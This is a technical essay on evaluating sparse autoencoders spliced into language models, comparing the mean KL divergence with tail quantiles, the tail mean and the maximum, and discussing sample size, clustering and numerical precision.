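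*Size Doesn't Matter* found a more severe failure at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, after dividing tokens into four equal groups by activation length. For the quarter with the longest activations, a standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the activations, and the variance explained was −184, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always guessing the average activation. For the other three quarters, the standard SAE did as well as the paper's alternative.

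According to the paper, the cause is how the encoder detects features. It scores each dictionary direction by its inner product with the activation, so doubling an activation's length doubles all its scores. Long activations then switch on directions that match them poorly. The alternative encoder relies mostly on the angle between the activation and each direction. Its two versions explained 25 and 33 per cent of the variance in the longest quarter of activations.

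Averages over all tokens did not reveal the problem. Both kinds of SAE explained about 77 per cent of the variance overall, and their KL scores were within 0.001 of each other, at about 0.984. These figures are difficult to reconcile with the −184 for the longest quarter of tokens, because an SAE whose squared errors on those tokens were 185 times their variance couldn't explain 77 per cent of the variance across a sample that included them. The figures presumably come from different samples or different ways of averaging, so the −184 is better read as evidence of a serious failure than as a precise measurement.

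It is also unclear how much a reconstruction of the wrong length changes the prediction. When *Size Doesn't Matter* swapped activations between random pairs of tokens, without an SAE, exchanging their directions produced 219 times as much KL as exchanging their lengths. But a reconstruction 9.5 times too long is a much bigger change than a typical swap. Later layers add their outputs at the usual size, so these outputs would count for only about a tenth as much in the sum. The quarter of tokens with the longest activations could therefore plausibly have high KL, but so far there is evidence only that their reconstructions are worse. The KL score is an average over all tokens, so it can't show whether KL is higher for this quarter.

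### Markers in chat models

Chat models use special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured KL separately at these markers in seven Llama and Qwen models. They compared SAEs trained on web text, SAEs trained on conversations joined end to end and cut into blocks of equal length, and SAEs trained with their own method, which processes each conversation separately in the format the chat model expects.

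The mean KL was higher at the markers than over all tokens in 32 of 36 cases, which cover 12 combinations of model and dictionary size under each of the three training methods. The table shows four of the 12 combinations. Each cell gives the mean over all tokens, then the mean at the markers, in thousandths of a nat.

| Model | Trained on web text | Trained on joined conversations | Trained on separate conversations |
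|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.29 / 167 | 5.05 / 111 | 0.33 / 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.44 / 1.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.6 / 40.1 | 0.28 / 5.35 | 0.12 / 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 / 2.93 | 0.08 / 1.02 | 0.03 / 0.57 |

The largest ratio is about 27, for Qwen2.5-3B with an SAE trained on web text. All four exceptions come from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, with SAEs trained by one of the two older methods.

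These results distinguish rarity in the test text from rarity in the SAE's training data. Turn markers are among the most common tokens in a conversation, so low frequency in the test text can't explain their high KL. But they hardly ever occur in ordinary web pages, so an SAE trained on web text has seen very few of them. Training on separate conversations cut the KL at Qwen2.5-3B's markers by a factor of more than 100. Lack of exposure can't be the only cause, because even after this training the markers had a higher KL than the average token in all 12 combinations.

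One possible cause is that a marker is often the first token of a conversation, where activations tend to have very large norms. The average over all markers doesn't show whether the divergence occurs at every marker or only at the first. If a conversation contained six markers and splicing caused a divergence of 1 nat at the first and none at the others, the average would be 0.167 nats, the same as for the web-trained SAE in Qwen2.5-3B. Separate averages for the first marker and the later ones would distinguish the two cases.

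Most of the divergences are also very small. The mean KL over all tokens is below 0.01 nats in 34 of the 36 cases, whereas splicing typically raises the loss in GPT-2 small by around 0.1. The SAEs that Li and colleagues trained may be much less sparse than those Gurnee tested, and sparser SAEs might spread the divergence differently across tokens.

Even so, a small group of tokens can account for much of a low average divergence. If markers made up 2 per cent of the tokens in the Qwen2.5-3B test, they would contribute about half of the total divergence under the web-trained SAE. The same SAE could then look much better or worse depending only on how many markers the test text contains.

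## What the mean divergence hides and what it measures correctly

When researchers splice SAEs into language models, they usually publish only the mean KL divergence or the mean loss increase. SAEs with the same mean can differ greatly in how their divergence is spread across tokens. For example, hypothetical SAE A has a KL of 0.10 nats at every token, while hypothetical SAE B has 0.01 nats at 99 per cent of tokens and 9.01 nats at the other 1 per cent. Both have a mean KL of 0.10 nats, but 90 per cent of SAE B's total KL comes from the worst 1 per cent of tokens.

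These divergences correspond to very different changes in the prediction. An even split between two tokens can become 57 to 43 at a KL of 0.01 nats, and 71 to 29 at 0.10 nats. At 9.01 nats, a token the original model was almost certain of may fall to a probability of about 1 in 8,000.

The mean does limit how many tokens can have a large KL, because KL is never negative. If the mean is m, at most a fraction m/t of tokens can have a KL of t or more (Markov's inequality). With a mean of 0.10 nats, at most 10 per cent of tokens can reach 1 nat, and at most 1.1 per cent can reach 9.01 nats. SAE B comes close to the 1.1 per cent limit, so a mean of 0.10 is consistent with almost any pattern between A's and B's.

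### Location and cancellation

The mean also hides where the bad tokens occur. Suppose legal documents make up 5 per cent of the test text and contain all of SAE B's bad tokens. One legal token in five is then bad, and the mean KL is 1.81 nats within legal text and 0.01 elsewhere. The overall mean is still 0.10, so someone studying how the model processes contracts could not tell from it that the reconstruction is much worse on legal text.

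Another problem with averaging the loss increase is that rises and falls can cancel. In the earlier three-token example, the average increase would be zero if the first and second tokens came next equally often, even though the KL is 1.46 nats every time.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) makes this point about compressed language models and recommends reporting KL alongside perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. It argues that symmetric noise added to a model's log-probabilities leaves perplexity unchanged. That holds exactly only if the noisy probabilities aren't rescaled to sum to one. Rescaling generally raises the average loss.

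If the original model is well calibrated, the average loss increase over a large sample approaches the mean KL divergence, so increases and decreases in per-token loss cannot cancel completely. Cancellation hides the most divergence in small samples and where the original model is confidently wrong.

### How precisely a sample gives the mean

Any sample of tokens gives SAE A's mean exactly. SAE B's per-token KL has a standard deviation of about 0.90 nats, so with 10,000 independent tokens the standard error of its mean is 0.90/√10,000, or 0.009 nats. That is 9 per cent of the mean, and a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.12 nats.

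Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from how many bad tokens the sample contains. A sample of 10,000 tokens contains about 100 of them, give or take 10. A sample of 1,000 contains about 10, and the standard error rises to 28 per cent of the mean. For the log-normal distributions from earlier, the standard error with 10,000 independent tokens is 7 per cent of the mean if the log standard deviation is 2, and 23 per cent if it is 2.5.

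A very small sample can also make the estimated mean look more precise than it is. A sample of 100 independent tokens has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of SAE B's bad ones. The estimated mean is then 0.01 nats, a tenth of the true value, and the estimated standard error is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, describe the same problem in small benchmarks, where the error bar has zero width if a model answers every question correctly. In their simulations, even with 100 questions, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. They drew the true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so most of the rates were easier to estimate than a probability of 1 in 100.

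Real tokens aren't independent, either. If bad tokens cluster within texts, a sample contains fewer separate pieces of evidence than its token count suggests. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the usual correction from survey sampling, due to Kish. The variance of the mean grows by a factor of

1 + ρ(n − 1)

where n is the number of tokens per text and ρ is the correlation between two tokens of the same text. For sequences of 128 tokens, even a correlation of 0.05 multiplies the variance by 7.35 and the standard error by 2.7. SAE B's standard error at 10,000 tokens would then be 24 per cent of the mean.

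Corrections of that size do occur. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it only 10 per cent on RACE-H, a similar test. Nobody appears to have published ρ for per-token KL, but it is probably positive because attention carries errors from one token to later ones in the same text.

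This imprecision matters mostly for small tests. On the 410,000 tokens that Karvonen and colleagues use in SAEBench, SAE B's standard error would be 1.4 per cent of the mean if the tokens were independent and 3.8 per cent if they had a correlation of 0.05. Lee and Heimersheim reran one of their perturbation experiments on 15 million tokens instead of 2 million and got the same result.

A comparison between two SAEs can be much more precise than either mean alone if both are measured on the same tokens. Miller recommends taking the difference between two systems on each item and computing the standard error of those differences. Suppose SAE B′ does 10 per cent less damage than SAE B at every token, so that the means differ by 0.010 nats. If a researcher measures the two on separate samples of 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the difference is 0.012, which is larger than the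 difference. If the researcher uses the same 10,000 tokens for both, it falls to 0.0009. Real SAEs won't match this closely, but Engels and colleagues found that small and large SAEs tend to have trouble with the same tokens, so using the same tokens should still help.

### The divergence between whole continuations

The best argument for the mean starts from the text a model writes, not from its individual predictions. Let P(x₁…x_T) be the probability that the original model writes a particular continuation of T tokens, and Q(x₁…x_T) the probability that the spliced model writes it. Each is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

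ln( P(x₁…x_T) / Q(x₁…x_T) ) = Σ ln( P(x_t | x_<t) / Q(x_t | x_<t) )

Here x_<t stands for the tokens before position t. Now average both sides over continuations that the original model writes. The left side becomes the KL between the two distributions over whole continuations. On the right, the term for position t doesn't depend on later tokens, and averaging it over x_t gives the per-token KL in that context. The result is the chain rule:

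KL of the whole continuation = Σ E[ per-token KL at position t ]

with each expectation taken over contexts from the original model. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) sets out the proof in these steps, and *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) cites Cover and Thomas's information theory textbook for the general rule.

The chain rule for KL divergence holds exactly, even if tokens are dependent and whatever the shape of the tail. If SAEs A and B keep their mean of 0.10 nats per token on text that the original model generates, the KL over a 100-token continuation is 10 nats for both, however unevenly the divergence is spread across tokens. The mean is the right statistic for this quantity because multiplying it by the number of tokens gives the total, which doesn't work for medians or percentiles.

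A small average divergence per token can therefore add up to a large total. *VeriCache* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured this total for language models that compress their key-value cache, the stored data through which attention reads earlier tokens. One compression method had an average divergence of about 0.023 nats per token, and the total grew roughly linearly to about 6 nats after 250 tokens. On average, the log-probability of a 250-token continuation by the original model is therefore about 6 nats lower under the compressed model than under the original, which corresponds to a probability about 400 times lower.

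The same compression reduced the accuracy of function calls to less than a tenth of its usual level, while F1, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping text, stayed above three quarters. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to accumulated small shifts, but their averages would look the same if a few large shifts caused most of it.

The total KL divergence over the continuation also limits how much the probability of any outcome, such as a correct final answer, can change. Mirzanejad (2026), in *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough*, uses Pinsker's inequality to show that the change is at most √(KL/2). At a mean of 0.10 nats per token, the limit is 50 percentage points after 5 tokens and 100 after 20, at which point it rules nothing out. An SAE with a mean of 0.001 nats per token would have a limit of 22 percentage points after 100 tokens.

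### Why ordinary test text is not quite right

The chain rule needs contexts that the original model wrote, whereas researchers usually measure KL on text that people wrote. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), for example, uses web pages and discards the first two positions. (Transcoders are relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing an activation.)

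Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, distinguish the KL between whole texts from per-token KL in the context of training one model to imitate another. In a KL between whole texts, the contexts must come from the distribution that appears first in the formula. Per-token KL can be averaged over any text, including web pages, but multiplying that average by 100 gives the KL of a 100-token continuation only if the model's own text would produce the same average.

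If the original model imitated its training data perfectly, its text and similar human text would be statistically the same. The mismatch therefore comes from differences between the model's writing and people's, and it could raise or lower the mean. It can affect an SAE like B much more than an SAE like A. If bad tokens made up 0.5 per cent of the model's own text instead of 1 per cent, SAE B's mean would fall from 0.10 to 0.055 nats, and the total over 100 tokens would fall from 10 nats to 5.5.

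The rule also requires the spliced model to be one fixed model that can generate text by itself, as it is when the reconstruction is spliced in at every position. When the reconstruction is spliced in at one position at a time, each KL value comes from a different intervention, so their sum isn't the divergence of any whole continuation.

Having the original model write the test text would remove the mismatch with little extra work. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) shows that summing the per-token KL along a single text approximates the divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts, provided the text is long enough and comes from the first model. For SAE B, the text would need about 8,000 tokens to bring the standard error down to 10 per cent of the total, even if bad tokens occur independently. Many shorter texts would work equally well.

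When a model generates text with the SAE in place, the contexts come from its own output. *ROTE* (2026), a memorisation benchmark, warns that after one wrong prediction the next context may be unlike anything in the test data, so errors on given text can understate errors in free generation. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says the effect of reconstruction errors on generated text "has not been adequately measured".

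### Spread damage and concentrated damage

The table adds up the per-token KL along a 100-token continuation. Two SAEs can have the same average total even when the KL is distributed very differently across continuations. If each token independently has a 1 per cent chance of being bad under SAE B, then 37 per cent of continuations (0.99¹⁰⁰) contain no bad tokens and 63 per cent contain at least one.

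| Bad tokens in the continuation | Share of continuations | Summed KL, SAE B (nats) | Summed KL, SAE A (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 1 | 10 |
| One | 37% | 10 | 10 |
| Two | 18% | 19 | 10 |
| Three or more | 8% | 28 or more | 10 |

In the first row, every prediction is almost unchanged, and SAE B does a tenth as much damage as SAE A. SAE B is worse than SAE A in only about a quarter of continuations. Clustering makes the mean harder to estimate, but it also leaves more continuations with no bad tokens. If SAE B's bad tokens came in runs of ten, about 90 per cent of continuations would contain none, and the rest would typically contain about ten.

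Damage concentrated at a few tokens can also change the model's top prediction at fewer positions. This matters because many systems generate text by always choosing the most likely token. Mirzanejad shows that this token can't change if the KL at the position is below g²/2, where g is the gap in probability between the top two tokens. At SAE A's 0.10 nats, the bound guarantees the same choice only where the gap is above 0.45. At SAE B's usual 0.01 nats, a gap above 0.14 is enough, but at its bad tokens the KL is too high for the bound to guarantee the same choice at any gap.

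The limit is nearly exact when two tokens hold almost all the probability. A 70 to 30 split, for example, has a gap of 0.40, and a divergence of about 0.08 nats is enough to reverse it. SAE A could cause that reversal, but SAE B could not on an ordinary token. If more than 1 per cent of predictions have gaps between 0.14 and 0.45, which seems likely for ordinary text, SAE A could change more choices than SAE B, depending on the direction of each shift.

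A single changed token choice can matter a great deal, because every later token then follows a different context. *Divergent Token Metrics* (2023) therefore proposes recording where a compressed model's token choice first differs from the original model's.

### What the SAE is for

Researchers comparing dictionaries to see which training method preserves the model better can usually start with the mean, provided that the tests are large and use the same tokens. Results from quantised models, whose weights are rounded to save memory, give this some support. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 quantised versions of one Qwen model. The correlation with benchmark scores was −0.72 for the mean KL, −0.69 for the median and −0.75 for the 99th percentile. In 41 versions of a second model, all three correlations were −0.86. The mean and the tail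 seem to rise together in these models, so it hardly matters which one is used.

None of these statistics predicted the scores among the versions closest to the original. According to Nikolić and colleagues, this is because KL tracks how many answers change but not whether they get better or worse, while gains and losses cancel in the score. This is a drawback when choosing a model to deploy, but it matters less for SAEs, which should preserve the original model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

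However, the evidence may not transfer to SAEs with different architectures or training objectives. Rounding disturbs weights throughout a model, and rounded versions may differ mainly in how much damage they do. Two SAEs could differ mainly in where they do damage, as A and B do, and their mean divergences would not show that difference.

A researcher explaining one prediction needs the KL at that position and can ignore the mean. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* holds that a replacement model should be able to explain the original's behaviour on its own and respond to interventions as the original does. SAE B meets the first requirement better than SAE A at 99 per cent of tokens. One run with the SAE spliced in shows whether a given token is among the other 1 per cent, so the researcher can discard the bad cases. SAE B is therefore probably the better tool. But researchers choose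 to study interesting predictions, and bad tokens could be far more common among those than among tokens in general.

The preference reverses for anyone who relies on the spliced model for every input, for instance to argue that the original would never produce a certain kind of output. SAE A changes every prediction somewhat but none drastically, while with SAE B one prediction in a hundred may be completely unlike the original's. A mean of 0.10 doesn't reveal this. Finding out how bad the worst tokens are and how often they occur takes a tail statistic and a much larger sample.

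If this user needs correct output, measuring KL on each input wouldn't fully solve the problem. Nikolić and colleagues measured KL on each response to a set of programming problems, for five quantised versions close to the original. The typical KL was only 8 to 22 per cent higher on the problems a version failed than on those it passed. If they averaged KL over each response, a single token that broke a long program would hardly have changed the average.

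## Tail quantiles, the maximum and the tail mean compared

The 99.9th percentile and the tail mean are the most useful statistics for describing an SAE's worst tokens, especially together. The sample maximum is much less useful because it depends heavily on how many tokens the researcher tested. Most SAE papers report none of the three.

All three statistics can be computed from the per-token KL values, sorted from smallest to largest. The maximum is the last value. A tail quantile is the value that only a chosen small share of tokens exceeds. For example, one token in a thousand lies above the 99.9th percentile. The tail mean, called expected shortfall in finance, is the average over a chosen share of tokens with the largest values, such as the top 1 per cent.

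### Sample size and single tokens

The log-normal example from earlier, with a median of 0.01 nats and a log standard deviation of 2, shows how precisely a sample can estimate each statistic. The standard errors below are given as percentages of the true value and are large-sample approximations for independent tokens.

| Statistic | True value (nats) | Standard error, 10,000 tokens | Standard error, 2 million tokens |
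|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.010 | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Mean | 0.074 | 7% | 0.5% |
| 99th percentile | 1.05 | 7% | 0.5% |
| 99.9th percentile | 4.8 | 19% | 1.3% |
| Tail mean, worst 1% | 2.7 | 18% | 1.3% |
| Tail mean, worst 0.1% | 10.2 | 40% | 2.9% |

All of these estimates converge as the sample grows. With 10,000 tokens, the 99th percentile is about as precise as the mean, but the 99.9th percentile is less precise because only ten tokens lie above it. The table omits the maximum because the maximum has no fixed true value to estimate.

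A percentile can also be unstable if it falls at a gap in the distribution. The hypothetical SAE B has a KL of 9.01 nats at exactly 1 per cent of tokens and 0.01 nats at the rest. Its sample 99th percentile is 9.01 nats if slightly more than 1 per cent of the sampled tokens have the higher KL, and 0.01 nats if slightly fewer do. The tail mean over the worst 1 per cent changes much less, and is still 8.1 nats if only 0.9 per cent of the sampled tokens have the higher KL.

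A single token cannot change a quantile much, because replacing one value shifts the others by at most one place in the ranking. It can change the tail mean more. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, raising one token's divergence from 10 nats to 30 adds 0.2 nats to the mean of the worst 1 per cent and 2 nats to the mean of the worst 0.1 per cent. If that token already had the highest divergence, the maximum rises by 20 nats.

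The quantile is robust because it doesn't depend on how far the values above it extend. If the 99.9th percentile is 4.8 nats, the tokens above it could average 5 nats or 15. The tail mean distinguishes these cases. Multiplying it by the tail's share of tokens and dividing by the overall mean also gives the tail's share of the total divergence. In the example, this is 2.7 × 0.01 / 0.074, or about 37 per cent.

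### Why the maximum keeps rising

If a share q of tokens exceeds t nats, the chance that none of n independent tokens exceeds t is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a token's KL can exceed t, the chance that none of n sampled tokens exceeds t shrinks towards zero as n grows. The sample maximum therefore rises towards the highest KL the model can produce, however rare that value is.

The next table shows the typical (median) maximum for two distributions that both have a mean of 0.074 nats.

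| Independent tokens | Exponential (nats) | Log-normal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 0.88 | 60 |

Two researchers testing the same SAE, one on 1,000 tokens and the other on 10,000, could thus report maxima of 6 and 20 nats and both be correct. The last log-normal value is above the ceiling of about 41 nats estimated earlier for a model like GPT-2, so a real maximum would level off before reaching that value and then mostly reflect the range of the model's logits.

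The maximum also can't bound the KL on unseen text. If the tokens are independent and come from the same distribution, the next one has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding the maximum, ignoring ties, and doubling the sample has an even chance of producing a larger value. But we can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 3/n of all tokens exceed the maximum, which is one in 670,000 for a sample of 2 million. This doesn't limit how large those values are, and it doesn't apply to a different kind of text or to inputs chosen to make the reconstruction fail.

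### Percentiles and maxima for pruned circuits

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used tail statistics to find where three published circuits fail. A circuit is a small subset of a model's components that supposedly performs a particular task. They measured the KL divergence from the full model's next-token distribution to the circuit's. For each input, they kept the circuit's own signals and replaced all others with signals from a second, "corrupted" input. Pairing each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted inputs gave a million pairs per task.

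In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany". The docstring task asks a small attention-only model for the next parameter name in a description of a Python function. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with a year later than the first.

In their main test, any input could be paired with any corrupted input. They also drew a million matched pairs per task, in which the two inputs differed only in details such as the names.

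| Task and pairing | Mean KL | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum | Maximum, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, any pair | 5.15 | 9.25 | 10.81 | 14.64 | 5.6 |
| Docstring, any pair | 3.91 | 8.03 | 9.46 | 12.07 | 5.6 |
| Greater-than, any pair | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.63 | 5.31 | 3.1 |
| Indirect object, matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 3.85 | 8.83 | 15.5 |
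| Docstring, matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 6.06 | 9.97 | 9.2 |
| Greater-than, matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 8.5 |

In the main test, the tails were at most slightly thicker than those of a normal distribution. The indirect-object circuit's 99.9th percentile was 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.1 for a normal distribution, and the greater-than circuit's tail was thinner than normal. These circuits don't fit the pattern of small damage on most inputs and large damage on a few. The indirect-object circuit was far from the full model on nearly every input, with a median divergence of 5.12 nats.

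Matched pairs gave a much lower mean and, relative to it, a much longer tail. For the indirect-object circuit, the mean fell by a factor of almost nine, but the maximum fell by a factor of less than two. This tail is still close to exponential. The 99.9th percentile is 1.36 nats above the 99th, and the 99.99th is another 1.49 nats higher. These steps would be equal in an exponential tail and would keep growing in a heavy one. The maximum is 15 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 13 typically for the largest of a million values from an exponential distribution.

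The appendix also gives different maxima for the same matched test. For the indirect-object circuit, the maximum is 8.83 nats in the summary, but the highest value in the list of the ten worst inputs is 7.07. For docstring, the two values are 9.97 and 8.73. The summaries and lists presumably come from separate random samples. If so, the maximum varied by more than a nat between samples, even with a million pairs.

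The lists of worst inputs were more informative than the maxima. The indirect-object circuit often failed when the gift was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace, which led uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso to suspect that components outside the circuit become active then. They add that the data contained only eight kinds of gift, so the circuit might do worse on others. An SAE researcher could look for causes the same way, by printing the text around the tokens with the highest KL.

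### How many samples a percentile needs

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also derive a confidence bound for percentiles that holds whatever the shape of the tail. Suppose a researcher wants a value that is very likely at least as high as the true 99th percentile. The sample 99th percentile won't do, because it is too low about half the time. They use a slightly higher value in the sample instead. With n independent samples, percentile p (written as a fraction) and a safety margin ε, they take the value at place ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up.

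This value is too low only if at least that many samples lie below the true percentile. Each sample does so with probability p, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. The bound therefore holds with probability

P( Binomial(n, p) ≤ ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1 )

| Percentile | Confidence | Margin ε | Independent samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 |
| 95th | 95% | 0.01 | 1,282 |
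| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 |
| 99th | 99% | 0.005 | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 |

With 1,049 samples, the upper bound on the 99th percentile is the sixth-largest value. About ten samples should lie above the true percentile, and the bound is too low only if fewer than six do, which happens about 5 per cent of the time. The bound is loose because the sixth-largest value is close to the 99.5th percentile, which can be much higher than the 99th in a heavy tail. A tighter bound needs more samples.

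The samples have to be independent, but the million pairs in the main circuit test were not, because each input appears in 1,000 of them. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs share one corrupted input. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso treat the million pairs as only 1,000 samples, which they consider pessimistic. That is enough for 93 per cent confidence in the bound on the 99th percentile, but far too few for the 99.9th, because even the largest of 1,000 independent values has only a 63 per cent chance of exceeding that percentile.

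Tokens from one text are dependent too. If one legal document contains forty bad tokens, they may all have the same cause. The most cautious approach is to count texts instead of tokens. Gurnee's 2 million tokens came from 16,000 sequences, which would be plenty for the 99th percentile but only about half of what the last row requires. The effective sample size is probably much higher, since two distant tokens in a text may have little in common. One could estimate it by measuring how strongly exceedances of the percentile, rather than KL values, correlate within texts.

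### Rankings that reverse in quantised models

People who publish quantised language models already compare tail statistics. In *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)*, Bartowski (April 2025) measured the KL from Meta's Llama 4 Scout to eleven quantised versions of it. The table shows how much a ranking can depend on the statistic, although it doesn't cover SAEs. "Modified" marks versions made with Bartowski's own changes to the quantisation code.

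| Version | Mean KL | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ3_XXS, modified | 0.164 | 1.60 | 4.23 | 28.2 |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 0.185 | 1.84 | 4.21 | 23.3 |
| Q2_K_L, modified | 0.217 | 2.11 | 11.7 | 24.2 |
| Q2_K_L, standard | 0.332 | 2.97 | 12.8 | 17.6 |
| IQ2_S, modified | 0.361 | 3.24 | 6.69 | 17.6 |
| IQ1_M, standard | 0.933 | 6.25 | 10.8 | 23.8 |

The version with the lowest mean has the highest maximum, while the standard Q2_K_L, which has the highest 99.9th percentile, has the lowest maximum. Across all eleven versions, the rank correlation between the mean and the maximum is −0.17, so in this comparison the maximum is almost useless for judging overall quality. Bartowski wasn't very worried about the maximum of 28.2 because the same version's 99.9th percentile was reasonable.

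By contrast, the mean and the 99th percentile put all eleven versions in the same order. The 99.9th percentile gives nearly the same order, except for the two Q2_K_L versions. The modified one has a lower mean and 99th percentile than IQ2_S but a higher 99.9th percentile, at 11.7 nats against 6.7. This probably isn't sampling noise, because both Q2_K_L versions show the same jump. Something about that format seems to break the prediction almost completely for a small share of tokens, between 0.1% and 1%.

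This barely affects the mean. If one token in a thousand has a KL of at least 11.7 nats, those tokens add at least 0.0117 nats to the mean, about 5 per cent of Q2_K_L's 0.217. A researcher who printed only the mean and the 99th percentile would miss the problem.

In the table, a log-normal distribution fits the KL of the modified IQ3_XXS quite well up to the 99.9th percentile. Under that distribution, the ratio of the mean to the median of 0.056 nats implies a log standard deviation of about 1.5, and the 99th and 99.9th percentiles both imply about 1.4. These values are close to the 1.5 that Felicio's results imply for compressed models on Wikipedia text. An exponential distribution with the same mean would have its 99.9th percentile at 1.1 nats, well below the measured 4.2. The log-normal fit is worse for the modified Q2_K_L, where the ratio of the mean to the median predicts a 99.9th percentile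 of about 7.7 nats, roughly a third below the measured 11.7.

Neither tail quantiles nor the mean tracked benchmark scores among the near-original versions that Nikolić and colleagues tested, so none of this shows that tail quantiles predict usefulness better than the mean does. Tail statistics measure only how often the prediction changes drastically and by how much.

### What tools and papers report

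Tail statistics are routine for quantised models partly because the standard software prints them. llama.cpp is a widely used program for running language models on ordinary hardware. The examples in *Perplexity*, the guide to its evaluation tool, include the mean, median, minimum and maximum KL, as well as the 99th and 99.9th percentiles. The program also prints an uncertainty for the mean, calculated by assuming that per-token KL is normally distributed. With hundreds of thousands of tokens, that assumption has little effect on the estimated uncertainty, but ignoring the dependence between tokens of the same text could affect it much more.

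Recent SAE papers report fewer statistics. *SharedSAE* gives one average KL per model. With SAEs trained separately for each model, these averages range from 0.186 nats for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.399 nats for Llama-3.2-1B. *SharedSAE* acknowledges as a limitation that averages over tokens give too little weight to behaviour on rare tokens, though it makes this point about explained variance and cross-entropy, not KL. SAEBench condenses KL into a single score.

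Plots can also omit the tail. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026), which studies models that generate protein sequences, plots per-token KL against the original model's uncertainty. This is a good way to see how KL varies with uncertainty, but the axes stop at the 99.5th percentile, so the plot leaves out the worst tokens.

Tail statistics would not be useful in SAE benchmarks if they were too noisy to distinguish one SAE from another. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured the noise in existing scores by running six of SAEBench's evaluations five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation was 0.2 per cent of the mean for the most stable scores, but 23 per cent for one measure of how selectively dictionary directions affect a concept. That measure averaged 0.094, and two SAEs tested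 once each would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

He then compared four variants of one SAE design, training each from three seeds. On several metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed. The variants differed by clearly more than chance would explain on only seven of 34 metrics, including all four of SAEBench's core reconstruction metrics.

The audit didn't include tail statistics, so how noisy they are in this sense is unknown. Measuring this would take only a few runs of the same SAE on different samples of text. In the log-normal example, the 99.9th percentiles of two SAEs measured on separate samples of 10,000 tokens would have to differ by about 50 per cent for the ranking to be trustworthy. With 2 million tokens, a difference of 4 per cent would be enough if the tokens were independent.

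### Numerical faults and unclear units

Rounding errors can also distort the KL. If two distributions are close, the KL is a tiny difference between much larger terms, so the errors can exceed the result. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured the effect on 16,384 tokens with an 8-bit version of a Qwen model, using 16-bit arithmetic. PyTorch's standard function underestimated the mean KL by 19 per cent and returned a negative value, which is impossible for a true KL, at 30 per cent of tokens. Setting negative values to zero doesn't correct the errors in the other values.

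These errors mostly affect small divergences, so they distort the median, and the mean of a very good reconstruction, more than the upper percentiles. Most SAEs have a mean KL far above the affected range. But Yang and colleagues found an error of 19 per cent even at a true KL of 0.0011 nats in BF16, a 16-bit format. Some of the means Li and colleagues report for their chat-model SAEs are below 0.0001 nats, and comparing figures that small requires knowing the precision of the calculation.

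Storing the original model's output in low precision has a similar effect. llama.cpp saves the original logits as 16-bit integers, and this alone produces a mean KL of 0.00055 nats when the unquantised Llama 3 8B is compared with itself. The 8-bit version has a mean KL of 0.00136 nats, so the storage format may account for about two fifths of that value.

Low precision can also turn a large KL into an infinite one. Yang and colleagues found that another PyTorch function returned infinity at about 98 per cent of tokens, because many 16-bit probabilities had rounded to zero. A single infinite value makes the mean, the tail mean and the maximum infinite, but the 99.9th percentile stays finite if fewer than one token in a thousand is affected. They recommend computing KL directly from the logits, which gave no negative or infinite values in their tests.

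Some researchers avoid infinities by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into both predictions. *TempQuant* (2026), which adjusts the output of quantised models, uses a share of 0.0001. However, this share then determines the largest values. If the original model is certain of a token to which the other model gives zero probability, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the KL is about 20 nats with a share of 0.0001 and 24.6 with a share of 0.000001. Maxima from studies that smooth differently are therefore not comparable.

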